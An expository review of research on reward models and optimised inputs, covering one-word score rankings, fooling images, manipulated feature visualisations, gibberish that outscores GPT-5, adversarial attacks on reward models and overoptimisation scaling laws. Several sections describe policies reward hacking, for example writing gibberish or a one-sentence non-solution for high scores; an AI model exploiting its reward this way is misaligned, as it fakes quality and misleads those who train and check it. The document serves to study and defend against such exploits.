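The low scores for minority groups are probably the most troubling result in the study, and they make a good test case. Christian and colleagues suspect that the scores come from the rejected answers in the training data. As support, they point to a similar problem in hate-speech detection software, which can wrongly flag harmless sentences because they contain words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". A reward model trained partly for harmlessness may similarly mark down any mention of a group. Christian and colleagues call the result "linguistic erasure".

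The "worst thing" question gives this explanation some support. A model that had learned hostility to a group should score the group's name low as the greatest thing and high as the worst. The Gemma-based "LOVE" model instead gave some of its lowest combined scores to ordinary names for groups, including "Africans" and "Jews", so these words did badly as answers to both questions. We would expect this if the network had learned that answers containing such words tend to lose. This pattern may still be harmful, because a policy trained against the model could learn to avoid mentioning these groups.

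But the explanation remains a conjecture. Developers document their training data poorly, as Christian and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't easily check how often the words appear in rejected answers. A bare group name is also an odd and possibly offensive answer to "What is the worst thing ever?", so a low score there is reasonable. A more direct test would be to take a good paragraph about, say, the history of a Jewish community, and check whether the score drops more when the paragraph names that group than when it names another. The study scored only single words, short phrases and strings found by search, so its results can't answer this question.

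### Exaggeration as evidence

Optimised inputs often look like nothing a person would write. Christian and colleagues respond to this apparent objection by calling high-scoring strings linguistic "superstimuli" and comparing them with the images that researchers use to study vision networks.

The idea comes from the study of animal behaviour, where a superstimulus is an artificial object that triggers a stronger response than the natural object. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands near the tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Although the rod doesn't look like a gull, it reveals something about how chicks respond to real gulls, because it exaggerates the redness, thinness and contrast that they respond to in a real bill.

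The Gemma-based model's preference for "LOVE" in capitals over "love" may be an exaggeration of this kind. If so, the capitals are no reason to dismiss the answer. But the rod alone would have shown only that chicks sometimes peck at odd things. Tinbergen learned which properties mattered by also varying the colour, contrast and shape of his models separately. The equivalent for reward models would be to vary warmth or capital letters in otherwise identical answers of normal length.

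### How far one-word answers can go

The one-word study scored every token, so it avoids one common objection to optimised inputs, that a flaw in the search produced the results. Sorting tokens by score still places those that the network happens to overrate higher on the list. This is much less of a problem for results that cover hundreds of words, such as the reversal under "worst thing ever".

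The best evidence for the case comes from complete rankings, which are available only for very short answers. A search over longer text finds only a few extreme strings, so nobody can check whether the rest of the ranking follows the same pattern. Christian and colleagues searched for longer strings and found broadly similar themes, but they describe that search as a proof of concept.

One-word answers are also probably out of distribution, although the questions ask for one word. The 2025 study acknowledges that single-token answers place "strong bounds on interpretability" and that it is unclear how the patterns would carry over to training, where the starting model and the penalty for diverging from it also shape what a policy writes. The follow-up adds that short answers limit the questions researchers can ask.

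One-token answers also limit which features can appear. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence, as well as biases towards the styles of particular language models. A ranking of one-token answers can't reveal a preference for longer answers, because they are all the same length, and a single word leaves little room for a writing style. Even if every word in such a ranking reflects something the model has learned, the ranking will miss features that strongly affect the model's scores on ordinary answers.

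*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for these features in ordinary text. The method compares higher- and lower-scoring responses and proposes explanations for the difference. It then filters the proposals with counterfactual tests, which change a suspected feature to see whether the score changes. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, it identified six possible biases. The researchers used the biases they found to build training data. Fine-tuning on this data improved three reward models on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking, and mostly preserved their general performance.

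The improvement suggests that the explanations had identified something real, though extra training data might have helped for other reasons. It also supports the idea that high scores contain clues to what a reward model has learned. But these responses were ordinary, and each explanation had to pass a test before it was accepted. An input from an unconstrained search is much further from ordinary text, so any explanation drawn from it needs at least as much testing.

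## The case that optimised inputs are artefacts of the search

Doubts about optimised inputs began with image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to evolve pictures that a classifier would label confidently, and hoped that people would recognise them too. Their search kept the best picture for each class, altered one at random, and used the new version to replace any picture it outscored.

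Fewer than 50 rounds of search produced images that looked like static but that a network for reading handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When the search altered individual pixels, AlexNet's median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. Another version of the search built each picture from a formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. With this version, median confidence reached 88% in 5,000 rounds, similar to AlexNet's confidence in real photographs. People still could not tell what most of the pictures were meant to show.

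The formulas could produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first guess was often close to the name the visitor had given the picture. But a search guided by the classifier's scores mostly did not find recognisable pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues think the main reason is that a classifier learns only to divide the space of images among its classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, so an image deep inside that region can get a high confidence score without resembling any photograph. A model that also estimated how probable the image was could lower that score. Reward models lack this estimate too, since they learn which of two answers people choose, not how likely anyone is to write either one.

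The team also added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. After 15 rounds of this, such images made up a quarter of the digit network's training set, but the network was just as easy to fool. For AlexNet, the median confidence fell from 88% to 12%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the new class, so it had partly learned to spot pictures made from formulas.

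Yet the images did share some features with the classes they were labelled as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. When the team evolved images on one network and showed them to another with the same design but different random starting weights, both networks gave the same label to 64% of them, far more than expected by chance with 1,000 classes. For about 97% of these shared-label images, the network used in the search gave the higher confidence. Both networks had apparently learned some of the same features, but the search had also fitted the images to the network it used. A fooling image can therefore be partly a picture of a learned feature and partly an artefact of the search.

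### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general case against optimised images as explanations. It calls a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data, and it shows two ways to do this.

In one example, they altered a classifier called Inception-V1 so that one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its strongest input produces a doughnut. They trained a small detector that outputs z = 1 for a photograph and z = 0 for an image from the search. This is an easy task, because the search starts from random noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. If f is the response of the original feather unit and d that of the doughnut unit, the new unit computes

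max(0, d − kz) + max(0, f + kz − k)

where k is a constant larger than either response. Take k = 100, f = 30 and d = 8. For a photograph, the first term is max(0, −92) = 0 and the second is max(0, 30) = 30, so the unit reports feathers. For an image from the search, the first term is 8 and the second is max(0, −70) = 0, so only the doughnut response remains and the search climbs towards a doughnut.

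Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer. They could shuffle the visualisations among the units or, with a small change, make a unit's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa. The classifier's accuracy on test photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other alteration needs no detector. Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The team therefore added "silent" units, which output zero over the whole range that photographs reach and switch on above it. In one layer of the classifier ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, while accuracy did not change. The altered network also gave the same predictions as the original on 10,000 new photographs and on 5,878 pictures of objects outside its training classes.

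Few people have a reason to tamper with a reward model like this, although a company might want to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues present the altered networks mainly as a proof of concept. But the silent units also illustrate a problem that can arise without bad intent. A network's behaviour above its ordinary range of activations can be independent of its behaviour within that range. Two reward models that score every training answer identically have the same loss, even if they score all other answers differently. Their accuracy on a test set of ordinary answers might not distinguish them either.

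### Different routes to the same label

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1 to find out whether ordinary training produces anything similar. If an optimised "cat" image shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, the image and the photographs should activate roughly the same units as they pass through the network.

For each layer, the team measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Optimised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through about the first two-thirds of the network, and the score rose in the last third.

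The team also checked whether any unusual image would give this result, using photographs chosen to contain none of the training classes. Two of these photographs from the same class still produced much more similar activations than an optimised image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

The main comparison covers only ten classes in one network, and the similarity rises in the layers closest to the final label. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in fine detail would be harmless. The important mismatch is in the middle layers, where units respond to object parts such as paws. If an image optimised to raise the "cat" score doesn't activate those units, it is a poor guide to how the network recognises a real cat. Researchers could make the same comparison in a reward model, but results from an image classifier can't show what they would find.

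### What a peak reveals about other inputs

Suppose somebody knows exactly which inputs a reward function scores highest and lowest, along with those two scores, and wants to predict the score of another input. Guessing the midpoint between the two scores is never wrong by more than half the range, and it makes no use of the optimised inputs themselves. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using those inputs guarantees a smaller error.

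A one-dimensional version shows why. Let x run from 0 to 1 and stand for the warmth of an answer. Consider two reward functions made of straight lines:

- r₁ rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.5, and then to 1 at x = 1.
- r₂ rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.5, and then to 1 at x = 1.

Both functions have their lowest score, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so even a perfect search would return the same inputs and scores for both. But at x = 0.5, one function scores 0.1 and the other scores 0.9. For any guess g at this score, the errors |g − 0.1| and |g − 0.9| add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. If the scores are 0.01 and 0.99 instead, the larger error is at least 0.49. Scores even closer to 0 and 1 bring this minimum as close as desired to 0.5, which is the largest error possible when guessing the midpoint.

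The optimised inputs don't even show whether the score at x = 0.5 is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. A network could plausibly compute either r₁ or r₂. For example, r₁(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 × max(0, x − 0.5), and many networks consist largely of units that compute such a maximum.

The highest and lowest points of a reward model also don't determine how it orders the answers between them, which is arguably what matters most. Both r₁ and r₂ give warmer answers higher scores, but a function with the same highest and lowest points doesn't have to. Let r₃ rise from 0 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.25, fall to 0.1 at x = 0.75, and rise to 1 at x = 1. If all ordinary answers lie between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, the warmer ones score lower, even though the warmest possible input scores highest.

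The proof covers only what the two extremes alone guarantee, so it does not undermine the one-word rankings of Christian and colleagues, which contain more than 100,000 scores for each model. The proof is also a worst-case result. Geirhos and colleagues stress that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often training produces them.

There is some evidence that optimised images are more informative for real units than in the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues discuss experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and others in which people saw optimised images for a unit and then tried to pick which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, so the images contained some useful information about the unit. But the task was fairly easy, since one photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly,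 and strongly activating photographs helped people more than optimised images did.

### What a linear reward would allow

Optimised inputs are more likely to reveal a reward model's features if the reward function belongs to a narrow class, such as linear functions, but the result still depends on the search.

In the earlier example of warmth and a rare symbol, r = x + 3y, and both properties lie between −10 and 10. The highest score is 40, at x = 10, y = 10, and the lowest is −40, at x = −10, y = −10. The function r = 3x + y has the same highest and lowest scores at the same points. A search for these points would therefore show that both properties raise the score, but not which one matters more. Geirhos and colleagues prove that linear functions of bounded inputs can be ambiguous in this way.

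They add that a penalty in the search can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the search maximises

x + 3y − (x² + y²)/2

Setting both slopes to zero again gives x = 1, y = 3, and these numbers are the function's weights. If the function also contained an unknown constant, the score at this point would reveal it. A single optimised input would then be enough to predict the score of every other input. (Someone who knew how much ordinary answers vary could recover the weights from the earlier penalised search too.)

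A limit on how quickly the score can change would also help, but only near the peak. If each unit of distance changes the score by at most 2 points, an input three units from a peak of 40 must score at least 34. At 50 units, the same limit guarantees only a score of at least −60, which may be uninformative. Ordinary text is usually far from the strings that an unconstrained search finds.

Reward models built on language models are far from linear. Their last layer is usually linear, but many non-linear layers compute its inputs from the text. Geirhos and colleagues looked for a link between linearity and ease of interpretation in 84 units of an image classifier. People found units somewhat easier to interpret when the search changed direction less in its first steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between change in direction and ease. A measure of the whole path's straightness showed no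 such link. The team calls this evidence preliminary.

In a conference poster on the work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Olah and colleagues' dog-fur example would meet this standard.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Some of the most striking evidence on reward models comes from policies trained by Zhang and colleagues. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. They used two versions of their search, labelled A and B here, which moved the policy's output away from ordinary language in different ways. Each policy trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, then wrote eight answers to each of 100 other prompts.

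For comparison, the team scored one answer per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5 and strings of 2,048 tokens picked at random. They repeated the experiment with a second reward model from the same series, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Answers | Average score, Llama-based model | Share above GPT-5 | Average score, Qwen-based model | Share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
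| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Search A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The answer from search B repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. The Llama-based model scored this answer 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

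On average, this reward model scores the answers from search B 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would choose the gibberish. It is hard to name a quality of good stories that "BrowserAnimationModule" exaggerates, whereas capital letters might exaggerate the warmth of "love".

These scores depended on the training. Before it, the answers from search B averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5's. Moving the output away from ordinary language was therefore not enough to produce high scores, and at first the output scored lower than random tokens.

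The scores may also depend little on the question. Under search B, the gibberish story scored almost exactly the average for all prompts, while GPT-5's story scored 13 points above GPT-5's average. The one-word rankings did depend on the question, since negative words overtook positive ones when it changed from the best thing to the worst. One story is weak evidence, but a simple check would be to score the same gibberish as the answer to many different questions.

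### Cutting the answers short

Because the gibberish is repetitive, Zhang and colleagues tested whether its short fragments earn high scores by themselves. They took the answers that search A found for the Llama-based model, cut them off at intervals of 256 tokens, and scored what remained.

The average score rose unevenly with length. It was negative for the shortest pieces and fluctuated at modest positive values for longer ones. At 1,792 tokens, it was still only about +7, roughly ten points below GPT-5's, but at the full 2,048 tokens it was above +30. If each fragment carried a feature that the model rewards, seven-eighths of an answer should score much closer to the whole.

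Zhang and colleagues interpret the jump as a sign that the reward depends on sequence length, but the test can't separate length from content, because the longer version also contains 256 tokens that the shorter one lacks. Those last tokens might raise the score by themselves or only when they follow the earlier ones. Reward models of this kind usually compute the score at the end of the text, so the ending could have an unusually large effect. Training also rewarded the policy for complete answers, so it didn't encourage a high score for the first 1,792 tokens alone.

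It would help to score the last 256 tokens alone, and then, separately, to replace them with an equally long stretch from earlier in the same answer. If the score stayed high after the replacement, length would be the better explanation, but if it collapsed, the content of the ending would matter.

### What the low scores for random text establish

Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers on both reward models. Zhang and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that reward models give unpredictable scores to anything unlike their training data. If strangeness were enough for a high score, random tokens should have scored well too. The models must therefore respond to something specific in the strings that the search found.

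Luck is also a poor explanation for the high scores. A search that tries enough strings will always find a few that score unusually high, but these policies succeeded on prompts they had not seen in training. The policy from search B had learned a pattern that reliably raises the score. For a given prompt, its eight answers had similar scores on the Llama-based model, with an average minimum of 42.78 and an average maximum of 44.54.

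But a learned feature must also affect the scores of ordinary inputs, so a reliable response to something specific is not enough. The silent units of Geirhos and colleagues respond to specific patterns that a search finds every time, yet they have no effect on the network's response to any ordinary photograph in the tests. A reward model with similar units would give low scores to random text and high scores to the right gibberish, but its scores for normal answers would not be unusual.

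Random tokens are also a rather weak comparison, because the strings from the search repeat a few fragments many times and random strings rarely repeat anything. The low scores for random text therefore can't show whether the model responds to particular fragments, to their order, or to repetition in general.

Whatever the reward model responds to in these inputs could still matter in ordinary text. Code fragments such as "InterruptedException" also appeared near the top of one Llama-based model's one-word ranking, perhaps because answers containing code often won comparisons in the training data. It could equally be a coincidence, since these models' vocabularies contain many code fragments. Some researchers argue that patterns like these are features of a different kind, which people don't recognise. The gibberish is clearly an exploit, but finding out whether it is also an artefact would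 require adding the same fragments to normal answers and checking whether the scores change.

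## The case that an exploit is itself a fact about the reward model

Training a policy against a reward model is itself a search for high-scoring answers, so the inputs that only a search would find may be the ones that matter most. A photo classifier, by contrast, may never be given a picture evolved to fool it. If such pictures reveal nothing about how it sorts photographs, most of its users can ignore them.

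On this view, it matters less whether the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 reflects a learned feature, because the reward model gives it a high score either way. Some researchers go further and argue that the strange patterns a search finds can be learned features that people don't recognise.

### Useful patterns that people do not see

That argument comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the alteration can exploit a pattern that does help predict the label. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label across the data. A useful feature is also robust if it stays correlated even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image.

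Suppose labels and a feature each take the values +1 and −1, and they agree on 90% of images. The average of label × feature is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the feature is useful. If a tiny change to the image can always make the feature disagree with the label, the average falls to −1, so the feature is not robust. Ordinary training doesn't account for this weakness, and a network will use the feature because it improves accuracy.

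To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They chose a new class for each image, altered the image slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

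| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most persuasive. If every dog is relabelled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats. The new classifier still did far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images and help to classify them.

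Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers who add a prior to make a visualisation, such as an optimised input, easier to understand may be hiding features that the network uses. The clearer picture would then represent the network less accurately.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built alterations that fool one network but do not transfer to others. A classifier trained on the altered images learned nothing that worked on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights, and separates them from examples that use predictive features of the data. People may also be able to see more of the patterns than the argument suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle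 of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and scored well above chance on most of them.

### From labels to comparisons

Part of this argument carries over to reward models. A reward model lowers its Bradley–Terry loss by using any property that helps predict which of two answers people chose, whether or not anyone noticed the property. For example, if labellers usually preferred answers from one language model, a reward model could lower its loss by learning that model's punctuation habits. Fein and colleagues measured biases towards particular models' styles, which could have arisen this way.

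The evidence from images doesn't carry over so easily to text. The altered images were almost identical to real ones, while a policy trained on reward alone can produce text very unlike real text. Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, because a reader can see every token, even if some seem meaningless.

Researchers could run a similar experiment with comparisons by taking pairs of ordinary answers, editing the rejected answer slightly until an existing reward model scored it above the chosen one, and recording the edited answer as the winner. They would then train a new reward model on these pairs, in which the visibly better answer is always labelled the loser. If the new model still predicted people's choices on unedited pairs more than half the time, the edits must have contained features that help to predict human preferences.

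For someone about to train a policy, however, the difference between a hidden feature and a blind spot may not matter much. The policy will be trained against one particular set of weights, and a blind spot in those weights can distort its training as badly as a hidden feature can.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

If exploits are a risk in training, it makes sense to look for them beforehand. ReQueST, a method from Reddy and colleagues, searches for hypothetical behaviour and asks a user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model averages the label probabilities from four classifiers and converts them into a reward. In the navigation task, good has a reward of 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

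ReQueST synthesises four kinds of behaviour:

- Behaviour on which the four classifiers disagree most, because a label there is likely to change the model.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to find cases that the model wrongly scores as good.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe situations that would otherwise be rare.
- Behaviour as different as possible from anything the user has already labelled.

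Maximising predicted reward exposes exploits because an agent will later maximise it too. A test on typical behaviour may miss actions that the model overrates, but a search for high scores selects for them.

In the navigation task, the model at first wrongly gave its highest scores to positions in the far corner, well past the goal. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more questions the high-scoring positions were inside the goal. The low-scoring ones were clustered in a trap, which the initial demonstrations had never visited.

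This error mattered because the agent started at the lower left in training but at the upper right, near the trap, in the test. ReQueST's final reward model recognised every unsafe position in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues also tested reward models that learned only from behaviour in the training environment. Those models recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When the agent started at the lower left in the test too, ReQueST did no better than these simpler methods and sometimes did worse.

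In the car-racing game, the search for high reward produced sensible driving and no exploit. The search for low reward produced examples of the car leaving the road as fast as possible, and removing these hurt performance more than removing any other kind of example. ReQueST again beat the methods that learned only from real driving, mainly because the car rarely left the road in their training data.

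These results support searching for unusual behaviour in general more than maximising reward in particular. In the navigation task, leaving out only the high-reward examples did not hurt performance, presumably because the other three kinds covered the same errors. The users were also computer programs with access to the true reward, whereas a real person might find some of the synthesised behaviour hard to judge.

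### When two reward models disagree

For text, the user would have to read many strange answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) replaces the user with a second reward model. Its method, Adv-RM, searches for answers that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. If two models learned the same task but give an answer very different scores, the answer is probably unlike their training data, and at least one of the scores must be wrong.

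The method trains a policy to maximise

r₁ − λr₂

where r₁ is the target model's score and r₂ is the second model's. The answer must also score higher on the target model than the starting policy's average answer to the same prompt.

The weight λ is there because disagreement alone can be misleading. Suppose one answer scores 5 on the target model and 3 on the second, and another scores 1 and −0.5. The first answer's scores are further apart, but both are positive. With λ = 10, the first answer gets 5 − 30 = −25 and the second gets 1 + 5 = 6, so the search picks the answer that the second model scores negatively.

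Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates poor quality. They trained two reward models on the choices of a larger one and used the larger model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary answers (correlation −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among answers from the adversarial policy. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but small differences between the models are little help in judging which of two normal answers is better.

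They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one and human judges disagreed with that ranking. For comparison, the team also trained a policy in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM attacks that succeeded | Successes for ordinary training continued too long | Flaw that Adv-RM found |
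|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

The human judges saw only about 50 examples for each method. When a large language model judged the attacks on the second reward model instead, it confirmed 24% of them, though Bukharin and colleagues point out that such a judge can be fooled too.

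Each of the three reward models had a different flaw, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. Models that learn the same features should be vulnerable to the same attacks, so these flaws look more like blind spots than shared hidden features.

The flaws can be partly repaired. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an adversarial answer as the loser and a good ordinary answer as the winner, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, but their best performance rose only slightly. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to one another.

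Removing the exploits made training more stable, so they were related to what went wrong in ordinary training. But the table also shows that ordinary training seldom reached answers as bad as those from the adversarial search. Bukharin and colleagues found that, in a similar experiment, a policy trained for too long still often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM also misses any exploit that both reward models score highly.

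### What training finds without trying

Tiwari and colleagues studied this gap between search and training in process reward models. They searched for tokens that raise the score, and they also trained a small language model on competition problems with a process reward model's score as its only reward.

With one reward model, Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. With the other, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract mentions rewards above 0.9, which matches the Qwen result better than the Skywork one. The small language model could hardly solve these problems before training, so it had little accuracy to lose. The experiment therefore shows that reward can rise without accuracy improving, which is a weaker finding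 than showing that a good policy became bad.

The two policies found different exploits. The policy trained against the Qwen model learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This reward model was trained to find the first mistake in a solution, and there was no mistake to find in a solution with no mathematics.

The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the original policy's average reward was 0.246 and the trained policy's was 0.641. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, depended on wording.

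A test on ordinary solutions would probably have missed this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased such solutions, a larger Skywork model's scores fell by only 0.02 on average. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that a feature with little effect on ordinary scores can have a large effect after training, because the policy learns to use it heavily.

The token search would also have misled anyone who relied on it, because they would have judged the Qwen model safe to train against. The search worked well against the smaller Skywork model and did not raise the Qwen model's scores at all, but the Qwen model was the one that a policy exploited within 100 steps. The policy could leave out the solution, which the search could not do because it had to add tokens to an existing wrong one.

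### How far is too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the general pattern several years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score for the answers first rose and then fell.

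They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting policy gave an answer one time in a thousand and the new policy always gives it, the policy has moved ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

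One simple way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score then follows

true score = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term is b log d instead of bd.

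With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2. This corresponds to 4 nats, or roughly to picking the best of 150 answers. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the true score is back to 0, and the policy is no better than when it started.

Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. An answer with a predicted reward 4 points above average will then be about 2 points better than average. The predicted improvement is too large, but a higher predicted reward still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from the reward model failing out of distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

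The true score here is only the output of another reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that two reward models may share errors that people would notice. The curve still supports the view that exploits matter, because a policy can gain reward while losing quality only if training has reached answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

### What a KL penalty puts out of reach

The usual defence against exploits is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with and without the penalty, though they note that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves but may not steer it towards better answers.

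The penalty protects better against exploits that the starting policy was less likely to write. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a particular 2,000-token string a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always writes that string diverges from the starting policy by 2,000 × 6.9, or about 13,800 nats. Even if the string outscored an ordinary answer by 26 points, the policy would gain from writing it only if the penalty were less than 0.002 points per nat. The divergence needed is somewhat smaller, because many similar strings may work equally well, but any substantial penalty effectively rules out gibberish of this kind.

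A habit of writing long answers is far cheaper. Suppose the starting policy stops after each sentence with a probability of 1 in 10, so its answers average ten sentences. If the new policy stops with a probability of 1 in 20 and otherwise writes in the same way, its answers average twenty sentences. The KL divergence is

ln(0.05/0.1) + 19 × ln(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.33 nats

With a KL penalty of 0.1 points per nat, doubling the length incurs a penalty of only 0.03 points. Even a slight preference for length in the reward model would outweigh that. Gao and colleagues note more generally that very small, well-aimed changes can alter a policy's behaviour substantially with little increase in KL.

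A small divergence does limit the average damage. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the true quality of the starting policy's answers follows a bell curve, moving K nats away from that policy can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the same limit on how far it can fall. For 0.33 nats, the limit is about 0.8 standard deviations. But the limit is weaker if very bad answers from the starting policy, though rare, are more common than a bell curve predicts. The divergence is also an average over prompts, so half a nat overall could mean 50 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

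Aouad and colleagues also ask how large K should be. They find that the achievable improvement grows with the square root of either K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this closely. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore increases the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats, and a policy that goes further risks over-optimisation.

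Tightening the KL limit can make a policy rely more heavily on simple features such as length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also found a similar rise and fall in quality.

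## What the spread and range of predicted rewards can show

The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 averaged 43.78 points on one reward model and 14.81 on another. Each model has its own scale, so this difference does not show that the first model has the worse flaw. The size of a score is informative only in comparison with other scores, and the result can depend heavily on which scores are used for comparison.

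### A scale with no fixed zero

Training on comparisons leaves the zero point of the scale open, separately for every prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that one can replace a reward r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y, with

r(x, y) + C(x)

where C is any function of the prompt, without changing the training loss. C(x) cancels because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. A network could therefore add 50 points to every answer about the blue sky, leave its scores for all other prompts as they were, and fit the training data equally well.

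Only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct. Anyone who needs that probability has to add a calibration layer to convert the scores.

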